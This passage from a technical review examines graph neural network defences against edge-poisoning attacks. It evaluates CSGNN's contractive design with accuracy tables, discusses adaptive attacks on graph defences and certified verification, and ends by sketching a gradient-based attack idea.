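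Eliasof and colleagues also argue that the continuous equations for F and A are jointly contractive in a weighted norm, defined as m₁ times the size of the edge change plus m₂ times the size of the feature change. This would still allow an edge change to move the features by up to m₁/m₂ times its own size. The argument assumes that two feature matrices always move closer together when the edges are fixed. But adding the same vector to every node leaves all differences along edges unchanged, so the original and shifted features stay equally far apart.

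### Accuracy on poisoned graphs

The main experiments use Metattack, a poisoning attack that changes edges to lower accuracy across the whole graph. It chooses the changes by estimating how they would affect a substitute model, usually a GCN, once it is trained. Eliasof and colleagues trained every defence on the altered graph, using 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent over ten runs. Polblogs is a network of political blogs with two classes and no node features, so each blog's input only identifies the blog.

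| Graph | GCN, clean | CSGNN, clean | GCN, 25% changed | Best other defence, 25% changed | CSGNN, 25% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.5 | 84.1 | 47.5 | 72.9 (Mid-GCN) | 74.5 |
| CiteSeer | 72.0 | 74.9 | 56.9 | 69.1 (Mid-GCN) | 72.9 |
| Polblogs | 95.7 | 95.9 | 49.2 | 63.2 (Pro-GNN-fs) | 87.4 |
| PubMed | 87.2 | 87.4 | 75.5 | 86.8 (Pro-GNN) | 86.6 |

Mid-GCN changes which graph frequencies a GCN passes on, and Pro-GNN learns a corrected graph together with the weights. The Pro-GNN-fs version also encourages neighbours to have similar features. CSGNN lost no accuracy on clean data compared with the GCN. It beat the best other defence by a small margin on Cora and a large one on Polblogs, but was slightly behind on PubMed.

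The "best other defence" column covers only the paper's main comparison. In an additional comparison, GARNET, which rebuilds the graph from its spectrum, reached 81.3% on Cora with 20% of the edges changed, compared with 77.5% for CSGNN. On Polblogs with 25% of the edges changed, the defence HANG reached 86.9%, almost the same as CSGNN. These figures come from the defences' own papers, so the setups may differ.

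When Nettack made five changes per target node, CSGNN correctly classified 83.3% of the targets on Cora, compared with 66.2% for Pro-GNN. On CiteSeer it reached 84.6%, slightly below the 86.5% of GNNGuard, a defence that gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes.

### How much of the gain comes from contraction

Eliasof and colleagues tested one version of CSGNN without the adjacency update and another, called ECSGNN, that enforces contractive feature updates. The table gives accuracy in per cent after Metattack changed 25% of the edges.

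| Model | Cora | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 47.5 | 56.9 |
| CSGNN without the adjacency update | 70.3 | 70.2 |
| CSGNN | 74.5 | 72.9 |
| ECSGNN | 72.3 | 72.9 |

The adjacency update accounted for 4.2 of the 26.9 points gained over the GCN on Cora, and 2.8 of the 16.0 points gained on CiteSeer. The rest, more than 80% of the gain on each graph, came from a network that leaves the adjacency matrix unchanged and does not enforce contraction of the features.

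Enforcing contraction did not help either. On Cora, ECSGNN was less accurate than CSGNN, its closest comparison, which lacks the constraint. This held on the clean graph and at every attack strength, with a gap of 3.6 points when 20% of the edges changed. On CiteSeer, the two were nearly equal. ECSGNN beat several other defences, and Eliasof and colleagues conclude from this that contractive features improve robustness. But ECSGNN also differs from those defences in its architecture, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of contraction.

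The architecture may explain much of the gain on Cora and CiteSeer. A GCN layer averages over neighbours, whereas a CSGNN layer adds a correction to the old features, so CSGNN can still identify a paper's topic from its own words even if many of its links are fake. A network that ignores the edges would show how well the words alone predict the topic, but the published tables do not include one. On Polblogs, the gain must come from how CSGNN uses the edges, because a test blog's own input contains no information about its class.

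Eliasof and colleagues also measured how much 350 versions of CSGNN from a hyperparameter search enlarged distances on an attacked Cora graph. About 9% enlarged them by a factor of more than 1.2, and none of these exceeded 40% test accuracy. They take this as evidence that contraction, or at most mild expansion, improves robustness. However, all the runs used an attacked graph, so the result does not show whether the expansive versions were vulnerable to the attack or would also have performed badly on clean data.

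Adding layers also had little of the effect the bound might suggest. With 25% of the edges in Cora changed, accuracy rose from 71.9% with two layers to 74.5% with four, and was still 74.3% with 16.

### Why bounds for fixed weights do not cover poisoning

Let f_θ be the network trained on the clean graph G, and f_θ* the network trained on the attacked graph G*. The difference between their outputs has two parts:

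f_θ(G) − f_θ*(G*) = [f_θ(G) − f_θ(G*)] + [f_θ(G*) − f_θ*(G*)]

A Lipschitz bound limits the first bracket, in which only the graph changes. The second bracket contains the effect of retraining. Limiting the spectral norm restricts the size of the weights but not their direction. For example, layers with the single weights 1 and −1 are both contractive but give opposite scores. If an attack on the training data flips the weight's sign, the predictions can reverse even though both networks satisfy the same limit.

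A bound for poisoning would also have to limit how far the trained weights can move when the training graph changes. Eliasof and colleagues do not prove such a bound. Their theorems compare two inputs to the same network, but their main experiments compare networks trained on different graphs.

Retraining can also help the defender. If many edges in the training graph are fake, a network with a flexible architecture may learn to rely less on each node's neighbours. It cannot adjust this way if the attack comes after training.

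Eliasof and colleagues tested CSGNN in that setting with two evasion attacks that add new nodes to the graph. On Cora, accuracy fell from 73.8% to 49.7% under one attack and 49.3% under the other. On CiteSeer, it fell from 73.2% to 32.5% and 30.3%. CSGNN did badly in the setting closest to the theory, where the weights stay fixed. These results are not directly comparable with those for Metattack, because the attacks add nodes and the data splits differ. Eliasof and colleagues did not test other defences, so the experiment does not show whether a GCN would have done better or worse. They suggest that the training procedure may need to change to handle evasion.

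### Adaptive attacks on graph defences

Metattack and Nettack, as used against CSGNN, do not take its design into account. Mujkanovic and colleagues show how misleading such tests can be. They surveyed 49 defences for GNNs, sorted them into categories and chose seven before running any experiments:

| Defence | Method |
|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features |
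| SVD-GCN | Replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation |
| ProGNN | Learns a corrected graph during training |
| GRAND | Trains on randomly altered features and neighbourhoods |
| GNNGuard | Gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes |
| RGCN | Represents nodes by normal distributions |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average over neighbours with a soft median |

None of the seven limits the spectral norms of the weights, so the results are not direct evidence about contractive layers.

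For each defence, the researchers designed attacks that used full knowledge of the model, its weights and the data. They first looked for simple weaknesses, such as vulnerability to edges chosen to attack another model. They then ran gradient-based attacks on the defence itself. If a component gave unusable gradients, they replaced it with a smoother approximation while searching for edges, then tested those edges on the original defence. They also tuned the attack's loss function and step sizes.

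SVD-GCN's low-rank approximation filters out most of the edges that Nettack adds, and its gradients are too unstable to guide an attack. Researchers noticed that the approximation preserves changes at certain nodes, often ones with many edges. They weighted each possible edge by how well it would survive the filter, which restored useful gradients. Developing a first working attack took them about three days. An attack on Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour, because the attacker only has to avoid edges that the filter would remove.

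SVD-GCN was much less accurate under an adaptive attack than under an ordinary one. In the experiments of Eliasof and colleagues, it had 52.1% accuracy on Cora after Metattack changed 25% of the edges. On a graph with the same numbers of nodes and edges, an adaptive attack reduced its accuracy to below 24% by changing 2% of the edges.

#### How much robustness remained

Mujkanovic and colleagues tested evasion and poisoning attacks on single nodes and on the whole test set. They measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against the number of changed edges. For attacks on the whole test set, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores the edges, because below that accuracy the defender would do better to discard the graph.

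Adaptive attacks lowered this measure by 40% on average compared with non-adaptive attacks. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others were not meaningfully better. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their original papers reported. Models that were more accurate on clean data also tended to be more robust, so these experiments showed no trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

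The researchers tuned the GCN in this comparison for robustness as well as clean accuracy, as they did for the defences. The tuned version had 64 hidden features instead of 16, no dropout and twice the weight decay.

The comparison still has limits. Many researchers had already attacked the GCN, so its estimated robustness is probably more accurate than the estimates for the defences. Most experiments also used just two small citation graphs.

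#### What the stored attacks show about CSGNN

Mujkanovic and colleagues published the altered graphs from their attacks as a minimum test for new defences. If a defence loses its advantage on any of these graphs, it is not robust in the worst case. Passing is much weaker evidence of robustness, because the attacks targeted other models. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the attack designed for a defence did more damage than attacks transferred from other models. SVD-GCN would have partly passed the test if the collection had not included the graphs designed to defeat it.

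CSGNN did better on these graphs than the other models that Eliasof and colleagues tested. This makes it less likely that its results depend on a peculiarity of Metattack or Nettack, but the evaluation was not adaptive. Eliasof and colleagues acknowledge that researchers should ideally develop a defence and an adaptive attack together.

CSGNN's formula suggests one way to design such an attack. The first feature update depends on the square of each edge weight, and the derivative of A² is zero at A = 0. The gradient of this update is therefore zero for every missing edge, so an attack that follows it would not add an edge even if doing so would change the prediction. Later layers may provide some gradient, but it could be weak. During the search, an attacker can replace A² with A in the first feature update. This restores the gradient for missing edges without changing the prediction for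 any real graph, because A² and A are equal when A contains only zeros and ones. For poisoning, the attacker would also have to account for retraining, as Metattack does with its substitute model.

### Certified tests against edge changes

Exact verification avoids the uncertainty about whether a stronger attack exists. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) computes the smallest margin between the predicted class and any other class over all permitted changes to edges and node attributes within a budget. If this margin is positive, no permitted attack can change the prediction. Unlike a Lipschitz certificate, the result does not depend on how loose a bound is.

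Verifying robustness to edge changes takes a lot of computation. In *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025) replace powerful general solvers with partial solvers, which run in polynomial time but may not reach an answer on their own. They report that this improves on the state of the art.

Nobody seems to have published an adaptive or certified evaluation of a Lipschitz-constrained GNN under edge changes in 2025 or 2026, although one could easily have gone unnoticed. A useful test would be to train the same GCN with and without a limit on its spectral norms, tune weight decay for both, and verify the same nodes with the same edge budget. This would measure the limit's effect on evasion, but poisoning would require a separate test that includes retraining.
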